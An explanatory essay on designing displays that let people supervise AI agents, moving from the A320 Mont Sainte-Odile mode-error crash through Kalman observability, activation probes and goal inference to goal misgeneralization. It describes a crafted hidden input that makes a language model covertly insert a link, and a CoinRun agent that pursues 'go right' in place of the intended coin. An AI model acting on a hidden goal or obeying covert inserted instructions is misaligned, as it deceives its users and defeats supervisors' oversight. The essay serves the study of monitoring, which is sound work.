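# Can agents with opaque learned internals be made observable by design?

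## What observability meant when designers knew the machine's logic

Observability is how well a person supervising an automated agent can tell from a display what the agent is doing and what it will do next in relation to the task. The idea comes from cognitive engineering, the study of how people work with complex machines. Much of the early work concerned airliner cockpits, where software flies for long stretches while a pilot remains responsible. The field uses "agent" loosely for anything that acts toward a task without step-by-step instruction, including both an autopilot and a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands. Engineers wrote the autopilot's logic, but the language model's logic came from training, and the people who trained it cannot simply look up what the model is trying to do.

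Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that designers must build two properties into machine agents from the beginning. Observability lets users see what the agents are doing and will do next, relative to the state of the process. Directability lets users redirect the machine fluently once they recognise a need to intervene. Christoffersen and Woods objected to the habit of blaming "human error" whenever a person and a machine together did badly. In their view, many such systems worked only because people made up for uncommunicative machines. Building the properties in from the beginning distinguishes observability by design from explaining a finished system later.

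*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), a method for building robots that work jointly with people, added predictability, the requirement that an agent's actions be regular enough for others to rely on when planning their own. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) later distinguished the two by time, with observability covering the past and present and predictability the future. The 2002 definition had already included the agent's next action in observability, and this wider sense is more useful for supervision because a supervisor who learns only the present state can only react. Under this wider definition, predictability is a property of the behaviour itself, as with a lift, which is predictable with hardly any display.

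A field study that Johnson and colleagues cite shows how the three properties differ. Scientists working with a robot in a desert could not watch it carry out their commands, which made problems hard to untangle. They also did not know why it made certain decisions, and they had no authority over actions that only the robot could perform. Better observability would have helped with the first complaint but done little for the last. The method aims for enough of each property to support the work that person and machine share, rather than as much as possible, because too much information can do as much harm as too little.

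### One knob and two modes

A mode is a named state of an automated system that determines how the system responds to inputs. The autopilot of the Airbus A320 has several modes for descending. In vertical-speed mode, the pilot dials a descent rate in feet per minute and the autopilot holds it. In flight-path-angle mode, the pilot dials an angle in degrees and the autopilot holds that instead. On the A320s of 1992, the same knob set both values and the same small window showed them, while a separate push-button switched between the modes. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as acting in a way that would suit one configuration of a device when the device is in another. The error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently in different modes.

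On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain about 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) reconstructs the approach. The captain had worked out in his briefing that he needed to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. Company procedure called for switching to flight-path-angle mode before the turn toward the runway. The captain may have put this off because the controller was giving compass headings, which are easier to follow in the setting that pairs heading with vertical speed. When the descent began, the autopilot was almost certainly still in vertical-speed mode. The display window would then have shown -33, meaning a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, where the crew expected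 -3.3. The aircraft was descending at an angle of about 11 degrees when it hit the ground, just under a minute after leaving level flight.

No one has proved how the wrong value got there. The commission thought it likely that the captain forgot the mode change or pressed the wrong button, or that he meant to stay in vertical speed and dialled the digits from his briefing without thinking. It considered an equipment fault very improbable but did not rule it out. *Airbus A320-111*, the entry on the crash in the US Federal Aviation Administration's accident library, also treats the crew's error as highly probable but not established. In every version, nobody in the cockpit noticed the descent rate in time.

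The pilots had the means to notice the error. The cockpit indicated the active mode, as certification rules required, but the letters were about a third the size of the numerals, and a pilot could read them only from directly in front of the display window. The manufacturer held that crews should confirm every selection on the main flight display. A white box appeared there for ten seconds around a newly changed mode, but a pilot had to be looking within about two degrees of the letters inside it to read them. That display showed the selected heading, altitude and speed, but not the selected vertical value. The flight director, a pair of crossed bars that guides the pilot along the commanded path, was centred because the autopilot was doing exactly what its settings required. It compared the aircraft's path with the command, so it could not show that the command itself was wrong.

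One signal did mark the descent as abnormal. The vertical-speed indicator turned amber about 40 seconds before impact and stayed amber. With 28 seconds left, the captain saw that the airspeed was high and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why. Breaking off the descent on autopilot would have taken about seven seconds.

The display is not the only possible explanation for the accident. The two pilots had 162 and 61 hours on the type, communicated badly, and were absorbed in lining up with the runway. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism commission found no evidence of a major intrinsic failure in how the cockpit presented the vertical flight path. But it concluded that the presentation suited a crew already aware of its path and could not adequately warn a crew with a mistaken picture of it. Two similar cases support that conclusion. In both, the crew was alerted that the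 descent mode was not the one they thought by a ground-proximity alarm, which Air Inter had not fitted to its A320s. Later A320 displays add two zeros, so that the same rate reads -3300, a change that required no new knowledge about the autopilot.

The pattern extends beyond one window. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists questions that pilots asked about cockpit automation, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Crews usually discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays. By then they could have little time to recover. The risk was greatest when the automation acted without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew's mental model had gaps, and feedback about present and future activity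 was weak.

Nearly three decades later, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) reports a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. The findings still include hidden or poorly communicated configuration changes. Woods now applies the same ideas to AI agents and proposes diagrams that track what a set of software agents will do next, though only custom-made examples exist so far.

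### What the designer had to work with

Still, the designer of an autopilot display has three advantages. First, the autopilot has a finite set of named modes. Second, it moves between them according to known rules. Pilots trigger some of these changes with a button, and engineers can state the rules for the automatic ones just as exactly. At Strasbourg, for example, the A320 would have left vertical-speed mode automatically at 204 knots with its flaps as they were set, but it hit the mountain at 190 knots. Third, the autopilot has named variables, such as target altitude, selected heading and selected descent rate. The software stores each one as a number and acts on it, so a display of that number shows something that governs what the aircraft will do.

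These assets were useful even after the crash. The flight recorders did not store the targets the crew had selected or some of the autopilot's modes, but investigators could still say with near certainty which mode had been active. They could infer it from the flight path because there were few possible modes and the behaviour of each was known. The same knowledge lets engineers formally test, before anyone flies, whether a display distinguishes the states that a user must tell apart.

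When an asset is missing, a designer can sometimes create it. Johnson and Vera give the example of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. The original model wandered at random and changed course when it bumped into things, so it had no planned route to display. A later model, the 980, builds a map of the room and plans a path. Its owner can look at the map of what it has cleaned, see how long the job will take and schedule the next run. This required a change to the algorithm; better graphics on the first model would not have been enough. Johnson and Vera argue that machine learning is in a comparable position.

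### How a neural agent is made

A neural network is a large amount of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Engineers choose the arrangement of units, but training sets the weights, in a process that *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes. The weights begin at some initial setting. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs fall from the right answers on a set of examples, and an algorithm changes the weights in a direction that reduces the loss. In the usual method, gradient descent, one step has the form w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest,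 and η sets the size of the step. After many steps, the engineers test the network on examples they held back, and they generally use it if it does well. For a network that acts, the right answer may be a move that a human demonstrated, or training may use a reward for good results instead.

The agent's policy is the finished function from what it perceives to what it does. The network's activations are the values of *a* in all its units while it processes one input.

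Suppose the policy controls a robot arm, taking in camera images and producing motor commands. Its designer has none of the autopilot designer's three assets, except that the inputs and outputs are named. An observer may see the arm "reach" and then "grasp", but nobody declared those as modes, so there is no list to check for a third. There are no written transition rules either, only one function whose output changes with the image. Some activations may represent a target position, but no engineer defined or labeled that variable.

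The loss is less even with a language-model agent. A language model is a network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. A program picks one fragment, appends it to the text and runs the network again. To make an agent, developers put the model in a loop. A program gives the model a task and a description of the available tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished.

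That outer program is ordinary software with a finite number of states, such as waiting for the model or running a tool, and known rules for moving between them. It also has a list of named tools, which may change during a run. A display can show all of this. But the choice of which tool to call next, and with what instructions, comes from the model's weights, so the display can't show the rule a supervisor would most like to know. There is also no named variable for the goal. The task is written in plain words, but it is an input, and nothing guarantees that the model is pursuing it as its author meant it.

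Many models also write a chain of thought, which is working they write out before they answer or act. Nobody has built in a fixed connection between this text and the model's next action, though the text closely resembles the missing variable. The A320's engineers did build in such a connection between the number in the window and the descent that followed. BDI agents, whose programs store beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit data, also have one by design.

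### Two kinds of opacity

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that deep neural networks are fully transparent in a purely mathematical sense, since anyone with the file can inspect every weight. But the weights generally can't be interpreted the way coefficients in a simple linear regression can. Each coefficient there belongs to a named quantity, such as income or age, so a reader can see directly what it contributes. Duede adds that one cannot know which algorithm a trained network carries out, because it developed during training and no person specified it.

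Stein and Raidl distinguish two kinds of opacity that people often conflate. Prediction opacity is not knowing which patterns in the world a trained network's function encodes, and so why it gives the output it does. Learning opacity is not knowing why training moved the weights along one path rather than another to produce that function. Full access removes neither kind. Engineers can record the whole training run, for example, and still not understand it. Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to training's sensitivity to the initial weights, the feedback in each update, and training's sensitivity to the data. Removing these features would change how networks learn, so they suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible. Their argument is philosophical, relies on an analogy with complex systems in nature, and deals with fairly simple networks trained on labelled examples.

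Prediction opacity is the pressing problem for someone supervising an agent in the middle of a task. A pilot can know which mode is active without knowing why Airbus paired heading with vertical speed. Learning opacity matters more to whoever builds the display. If a small difference in starting weights or data can change what training produces, an interpretation of certain activations in one network may not hold for its successor, and the work may have to be redone for every new version. The autopilot's designers did not have this problem because a specification defined what each variable was for.

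The A320's window had a number to show because an engineer had created and named a variable before the aircraft flew. A supervisor of a neural agent can in principle have access to everything, including the inputs, the outputs, any text the agent writes, all the weights, and the activations at every step, but no variable is labeled "intention". To design a display, someone would first have to find a quantity, computed from all that material, from which a person could predict what the agent will do next while there is still time to redirect it.

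## When a display is enough to reveal an agent's state

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, has an exact test for whether a set of measurements is enough to work out a machine's internal state. Rudolf Kalman introduced it in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960). He defined a system's state as the smallest set of numbers someone must know now to predict its later behavior. Outputs are whatever an observer can measure directly, such as a car's speed on the speedometer or its position by eye. A system is completely observable if its outputs over some finite period determine the whole state. Unlike the cognitive engineers' sense of the word, this definition leaves out the task and the person, but it is precise enough to calculate with.

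### Measuring position and measuring velocity

The test applies to linear systems, in which each number in the next state is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the present one. With x for the state and y for the measurement at time step k:

x(k+1) = A x(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

The matrix A holds the weights that carry the state forward one step, and C picks out what the instruments measure. The first measurement is then C x(0), the next is CA x(0), the one after that CA² x(0), and so on. For a state of n numbers, stack the matrices on top of each other:

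O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹]

The rank of O is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. If the rank is n, only one starting state fits the measurements, but if it is lower, at least two starting states produce identical measurements forever. Measurements after step n − 1 would not help, because once one step adds no new information, later steps add none either. In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) gave the condition in this rank form and concluded that experiments on a system's inputs and outputs identify only the part that the inputs can influence and the outputs reflect.

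Suppose an object moves in a straight line at constant velocity and is measured once a second. Its state is its position and velocity, and each second its position changes by its velocity, so A = [1 1; 0 1]. An instrument that measures position has C = [1 0], so CA = [1 1]. Stacking C on CA gives [1 0; 1 1], which has rank 2, so two position readings are enough to determine both position and velocity. For example, an object at 100 metres and then at 120 metres a second later is moving at 20 metres per second.

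If the instrument is a speedometer instead, C = [0 1]. CA is also [0 1], so the stack is [0 1; 0 1] and its rank is 1. Two cars travelling at the same speed five kilometres apart give the same reading at every moment, so an observer can't tell them apart however long they watch. Someone who already knew a car's starting point could track its position from there, but they would have to learn the starting point from a source other than the display.

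A supervisor may not need the whole state, though. The speedometer is enough to predict how far the car will travel in the next minute. Recovering only a chosen quantity requires a weaker property, which control theorists call functional observability. It holds if and only if the quantity is a combination of the rows in the stack.

### Which machine states can share a label

An autopilot's modes are discrete, so matrices are of little use for analyzing them. In 2002 Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a check for machines with such modes. It requires a model of the machine, including the changes it makes by itself; a list of which machine states the user must tell apart for the task; the display; and the user's own model of how the machine responds. The check runs the two models side by side to find any point where they diverge. An interface is adequate if the user can always predict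 from the display every response that matters to the task, even if everything else is hidden.

Suppose a program updates a company's customer database in three stages. It copies the records, checks its proposed changes on the copy, and then writes them into the live database. It moves between stages automatically, and the supervisor has a Cancel button.

| Internal state | Effect of pressing Cancel | First display | Revised display |
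|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Program stops, database unchanged | Working | Preparing |
| Checking | Program stops, database unchanged | Working | Preparing |
| Writing | Program stops, database half changed | Working | Writing |

The first display fails because a supervisor who sees "Working" can't tell whether pressing Cancel will leave the database untouched or damaged. Whether the revised display is adequate depends on the supervisor's task. It is enough for someone who only needs to know what Cancel will do now, even though it doesn't separate copying from checking. But a supervisor who must also know whether writing could start at the next change of stage needs that separation, because writing can start only directly after checking.

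Checking pairs of states like this resembles the much older problem of determining whether two internal states ever lead to a visible difference. Kalman's result and Edward Moore's theorem on finite automata (machines with a fixed list of states) both address that problem, and Kalman concluded that they concern the same abstract facts. Degani and Heymann's check also takes the task into account, which determines which differences matter.

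### What happens without a usable model

Both tests start from a model of the machine, and a wrong model can make a bad display pass. If the database program has an undocumented rule that makes it start writing early when disk space runs low, the revised display will still pass, but the program will surprise the supervisor. Kalman's method for estimating a hidden state also depends on an accurate model, because it runs an exact copy of the system's dynamics and corrects the copy whenever its predicted measurement differs from the real one.

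People also need a correct model of how the system works. *Striving for safety* (Flach, Carroll and colleagues, 2015), which applies observability to whole organisations, describes fast-food restaurants that mopped their floors with an enzyme cleaner. The cleaner works only in cold water, yet 62% of the employees who used it reported using warm or hot water. They could see the floor and the bucket, but they had the wrong idea of how the cleaner worked.

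A neural network is an unusual case because it is its own exact model. When the network is small, engineers can adapt Kalman's test to it. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026), in *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 units to keep a simulated aircraft near a point on the ground. A second program was given the aircraft's dynamics and the trained policy in advance, and tried to estimate the aircraft's position and velocity relative to that point from its steering commands alone.

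The network is nonlinear, so Enriquez Fernandez and Bird approximated it by a linear system at each moment and built the stack from those approximations. They then examined the stack's singular values, which show how strongly a change in the state affects the measurements. A value near zero means that some change in the state barely affects them. In their simple example, if the aircraft flies a perfect circle around its target, the bank angle never changes, so an observer can tell that it is somewhere on the circle but not where. The turns that brought it onto the circle are more informative than the circling that follows.

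Approximation makes the test less conclusive. *On the Number of Observation Nodes in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) explains that nonlinear systems have several non-equivalent definitions of observability. Passing the usual rank condition guarantees only local observability, which roughly means that an observer can tell a state from nearby ones, and failing it does not prove that the state is hidden.

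In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) analysed language models as dynamical systems without the nonlinear rank test, because language models lack the smoothness it assumes. They treated the window of text that the model reads at each step as its state. Once the model has written enough to fill the window, the window contains only the model's output, so anyone who has the output knows the state. A reader who also sees the original prompt knows the state from the start.

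This result does not hold when a provider places hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. Liu and colleagues tried 100 different one-token system prompts on two older models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. Up to about 35% of the resulting internal trajectories produced identical text in GPT-2, and about 20% did in LLaMA-2-7B. They also used optimisation to construct a hidden input that made LLaMA-2-7B write the same words as it would with a harmless one up to a chosen point, then insert a link to another website. A person reading the output could not have told the two inputs apart until the link appeared. A display for a language-model agent therefore has to include at least everything that enters the model.

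A supervisor who can see the full text on screen could still have no idea what the agent is about to do, even though its state would be observable in Kalman's sense. Someone with both the text and the weights could run a copy of the model to see what it is likely to write next. But the copy is as opaque as the original, and forecasting several actions ahead would also require simulating the tools, files and people that the agent deals with.

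A more basic difficulty for the interface check is the number of states. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model by current standards, passes 4,096 numbers from one layer to the next for each fragment of text. Even if each number could only be on or off, there would be 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ combinations, about 1 followed by 1,233 zeros. That is too many to check pair by pair, and nobody has a specification that would sort them into groups.

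### Testing a display by what it helps predict

If no one can check a display against a specification, it is still possible to test it against what the agent goes on to do. The test needs two forecasters. One sees the task and the agent's actions so far, and the other sees the same things plus the display. Both forecast some behaviour that matters, such as whether the agent will delete files within its next five steps, on runs that played no part in building either forecaster. The value of the display is the difference in their errors:

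gain = average loss without the display − average loss with it

A common choice of loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose an agent deletes files in half its runs, and its earlier actions don't help predict which. Without a display, the best forecast is 50% for each run, for a loss of 1 bit. If a display is right 90% of the time and the forecaster gives its answer a 90% probability, the average loss falls to about 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53. But if the agent's earlier actions already pointed to the same answer as the display in every run, the gain would be zero, even though the display was still 90% accurate.

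A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a network's activations. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to detect when a language model was predicting the next fragment of text badly. On GPT-2, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.514 with the model's error. The correlation fell to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the confidence of the model's output and the overall size of the activations. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed 60.3% of the apparent signal on average. The remaining signal was modestly useful. On question-answering tasks, a probe that flagged 20% of cases caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a monitor of output confidence had missed. Predicting the next fragment is far simpler than pursuing a plan, but a display of plans needs the same control.

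The main advantage of testing by prediction over the formal checks is that it requires no theory of what the activations mean, but its result is weaker. Degani and Heymann's check covers every state in the model, whereas a prediction test supports conclusions only about situations like the ones sampled and the version of the agent tested. A forecaster can also do well on average but fail on the rare runs that matter most. If the forecaster is a program, its success does not show that a person could have done as well with the same display. Studies of monitorability, which measure how well a monitor predicts a chosen property of an agent's behaviour, share these limits.

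### From prediction to intervention

A better forecast helps a supervisor only if it changes what the supervisor does. A useful display must therefore distinguish states that call for different interventions, early enough for the supervisor to act and without requiring more attention than the supervisor has. These requirements apply whether the display shows a goal inferred from behaviour, a plan the agent has written out, or a signal read from its activations.

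As in the database example, the first requirement is that the display distinguish between states that call for different responses from the supervisor. It is worth showing whether the agent is about to write to the test copy or the live database, because the supervisor may allow one and stop the other. A display that separates "about to read a file" from "about to search the web" may predict the agent's next step very well, but it is of no use if the supervisor would allow both.

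Lead time is the interval between the moment a signal becomes readable and the last moment at which intervention still helps. During that interval, a person has to notice the signal, understand it and decide what to do. At Strasbourg, the amber vertical-speed indicator gave the crew a lead time of roughly 33 seconds, after allowing for the time needed to break off the descent. The revised database display gives no lead time if the aim is to prevent any writing, because its label changes only when writing begins. Showing "Checking" separately would create a lead time as long as the check. A designer can also create lead time by making the program wait for approval before each irreversible command, though this takes up the supervisor's time. The prediction test should use only what the display showed early enough for someone to intervene, because a signal that becomes accurate as the agent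 acts may score well and still come too late.

People have limited attention, even when warnings come early. The A320's displays distinguished its two descent modes, so the cockpit could have passed a formal check that assumed the pilots read them. For someone supervising software agents, the number of alarms may be a bigger obstacle than the size of the letters. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps a day and ten of them call for intervention. A display that flags nine of those ten, along with 2% of the harmless steps, raises about 209 alarms, of which about one in 23 is genuine. Reviewing them all at two minutes each takes about seven hours.

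Raising the alarm threshold would reduce that number, but the alarm would miss more of the steps that matter. Flach and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between two kinds of error, and the right threshold depends on how harmful each one is. Waiting for more evidence can reduce both kinds of error, but it leaves less time to act.

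## Attributing goals to an agent that does not represent them explicitly

Knowing an agent's goal would help a supervisor predict many of its actions without a separate forecast for each. Someone who knows that a delivery robot is heading for the loading bay can expect it to call the lift, wait at a closed door and go around a pallet. But a trained network has no variable labelled "goal", so a display could only show an inferred one. Researchers disagree about what it means to attribute a goal to an agent this way.

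### What it means to say that an agent has a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system whenever doing so helps them predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win, and Dennett's view does not require anything inside the program to correspond to the wanting. This view is close to the prediction test for displays, because it judges an attributed goal by whether it improves predictions. But Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that if two different goals both predict well, each in its own context, then both attributions are correct on this view. They conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only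 how well an observer's model fits the system.

Realists about mental representation hold the stricter view that an agent has a goal only if some internal state plays the goal's causal role, so that changing the state would change what the agent pursues. BDI agents meet this condition by design, but a trained network may not, even if it behaves as though it had a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brains represented progress through a task and did not need to represent the goal itself. They also imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. Its brain might contain no state that stands for cheese, because its surroundings are part of what directs it toward cheese.

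Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to read goals from networks directly. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This result is only weak evidence against realism, because the classifier used raw weights, not the activations of a running agent, and other researchers have found signs of plans in activations.

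Causal accounts are based on how behaviour would change if the world worked differently. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent, roughly, if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. If a rock fits a pipe and blocks it, someone could predict this effect by supposing that the rock wants to stop the water, but the rock is not an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A thermostat is not an agent either, because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater to cool the room. A policy that developers have trained by reward and then frozen is generally not an agent, because only retraining would adapt it. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the training process as the agent, although a supervisor has to deal with the finished policy.

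Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, apply a similar idea to particular outcomes. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth $6,000 and the insurance pays $10,000, so the fire leaves Bob $4,000 better off. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would gain $10,000 by leaving the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still gain nothing by leaving the garage alone, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

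This test requires knowing what the agent values. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent would behave optimally after any such intervention and adapts only when it gains by doing so.

### Inferring a goal one step at a time

In Bayesian inverse planning, an observer lists the possible goals, works out how an agent with each goal would act, and shifts belief toward the goals that make the observed actions likely. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, use a form of it that Baker and colleagues published in 2009. The probability of action a in state s, for an agent with goal g, is

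P(a | s, g) = exp(Q_g(s, a)/τ) / Σ_a′ exp(Q_g(s, a′)/τ)

Q_g(s, a) is the total reward that an agent with goal g can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The temperature τ sets how reliably the agent chooses well. When τ is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and when τ is very large it acts almost at random. Bayes' rule then combines the observed actions:

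P(g | a₁, …, a_t) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(a_t | s_t, g)

Suppose a robot moves on a grid, one square at a time. It goes north through a corridor of ten squares and comes out into a hall with an open stairwell to the west (goal A) and a charging dock to the east (goal B). The supervisor initially assigns each goal a probability of 1/2. Each step north is equally likely under both goals, so after ten steps both probabilities are still 1/2.

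In the hall, the robot starts moving west. Suppose each step west has a probability of 0.6 under goal A and 0.3 under goal B. After one step, the belief in A is

(1/2 × 0.6) / (1/2 × 0.6 + 1/2 × 0.3) = 2/3

Each further step doubles the odds again, from 2:1 to 4:1, 8:1 and 16:1, so the belief rises to 4/5, then 8/9, then 16/17, or about 94%, after the fourth step. If the stairwell is four squares into the hall and the supervisor waits for 95% certainty, the robot falls before the supervisor acts. Stopping it after the first step would leave three squares to spare, but if the beliefs are well calibrated, about one in three such stops would be unnecessary. The long approach up the corridor gave no warning. A designer can sometimes get an earlier signal by making the agent move in ways that reveal its goal.

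A goal inferred this way contains no information beyond the actions and the observer's assumptions. Displaying it would not help a forecasting program that already does the same calculation. It might still help a person, because few people can do these calculations while watching a robot.

The method also depends on the list of goals. If the robot is going to a vending machine beside the stairwell that the supervisor left off the list, the observer's belief that it is going to the stairwell will rise just as quickly. Lepers and colleagues note that the agent's behaviour is unlikely to match any listed possibility perfectly unless the observer's assumptions about its rewards and surroundings are right for at least one of them.

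### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general problem of working out a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same policy. The simplest example is a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal and therefore fits any behaviour.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. The ambiguity matters more when two goals produce the same behaviour in the situations observed so far but different behaviour elsewhere. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that an observer can resolve this ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments.

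*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that observing an agent in more environments may not resolve. It defines a planner, p, as whatever turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all the agent's skills and mistakes. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. A robot that goes to its charging dock might want to be there and be good at getting what it wants, want to stay away and be perfectly bad at it, or have no preference and follow a fixed routine.

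The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They define the reversed planner, −p, by −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Reversing both parts takes only a little extra code, so the explanation with the opposite goal is about as simple as the original. Explanations with no real goal can be simpler still. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, which takes little more code than the policy itself. A sensible account of a human has to describe the person's goals and biases separately, so it is probably longer. These results depend on the choice of programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue for them only in languages they consider reasonable.

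Their main concern was that a machine that infers what a person wants and then acts on it could mistake a goal for its opposite, which could be disastrous. This problem is less serious for a supervisor who only needs a forecast, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. A greater risk for the supervisor is that two goals fit the agent's behaviour so far but imply different behaviour in the next situation.

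One way to narrow the possibilities is to assume that the agent is roughly rational. The formula for inverse planning does this by treating mistakes as random and serious mistakes as rare, which rules out an agent that always acts against its own goals. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observations alone cannot justify this assumption. It also fails when mistakes are systematic, because an agent that keeps turning into the same dead end by mistake will appear to want to be there.

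An observer can also, in principle, infer an agent's goals by varying its environment, but only under strong conditions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, list these conditions as full observability, optimal behaviour, perfect generalisation to new environments and an observer who can design those environments. They consider these unlikely to hold for agents based on language models. They also cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between an agent's internal model of the world and its environment strictly limit what anyone can infer about the agent's goals.

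### Two goals that looked the same in training

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward, and no one could tell which goal the agent had learned by watching it succeed on these levels.

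When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment. Its agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that just kept moving right, with random jumps. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent probably did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

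The goal "go to the wall" would also have explained most of this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues tested it by making the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which favours "go right".

They also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the estimate typically peaked just before the wall, yet the agent kept going. A supervisor could easily have taken the estimate as a direct reading of the agent's goal and so expected the agent to stop there.

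Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level would go for coins anywhere in the level. Ward and colleagues apply their test of intention to the original agent and to one with more varied training. When the coin is right in front of the original agent, it still heads for the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. In the same situation, the agent with more varied training stops heading for the end, so it did intend to get the coin.

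All of these experimenters already suspected that the coin's position mattered, but someone supervising a deployed agent may not know which feature to vary. Armstrong and colleagues had some success with a proprietary algorithm that looks for the ambiguity. It compared images from the new levels with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two candidate goals. A person then chose between them by looking at a typical image for each. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This result is far from perfect, but displaying the candidate goals is useful because it shows a person what training has left unsettled before the agent has to act on it.

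### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum-entropy goal-directedness. An observer starts with a candidate utility function U, which gives each outcome a value. For every level of success an agent could have at U, the observer builds a model agent that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. These models have the same general form as the one in inverse planning, with a rationality parameter β in place of 1/τ. The score is the accuracy of the best model's predictions minus the accuracy of random guessing:

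MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π_β is the model agent, n is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over the real agent's behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best model assigns that choice a probability of 80%, and its average log probability is −0.50 (using natural logarithms). Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always avoids it. The score measures how strongly the cheese governs the mouse's behaviour, but someone also has to check whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it.

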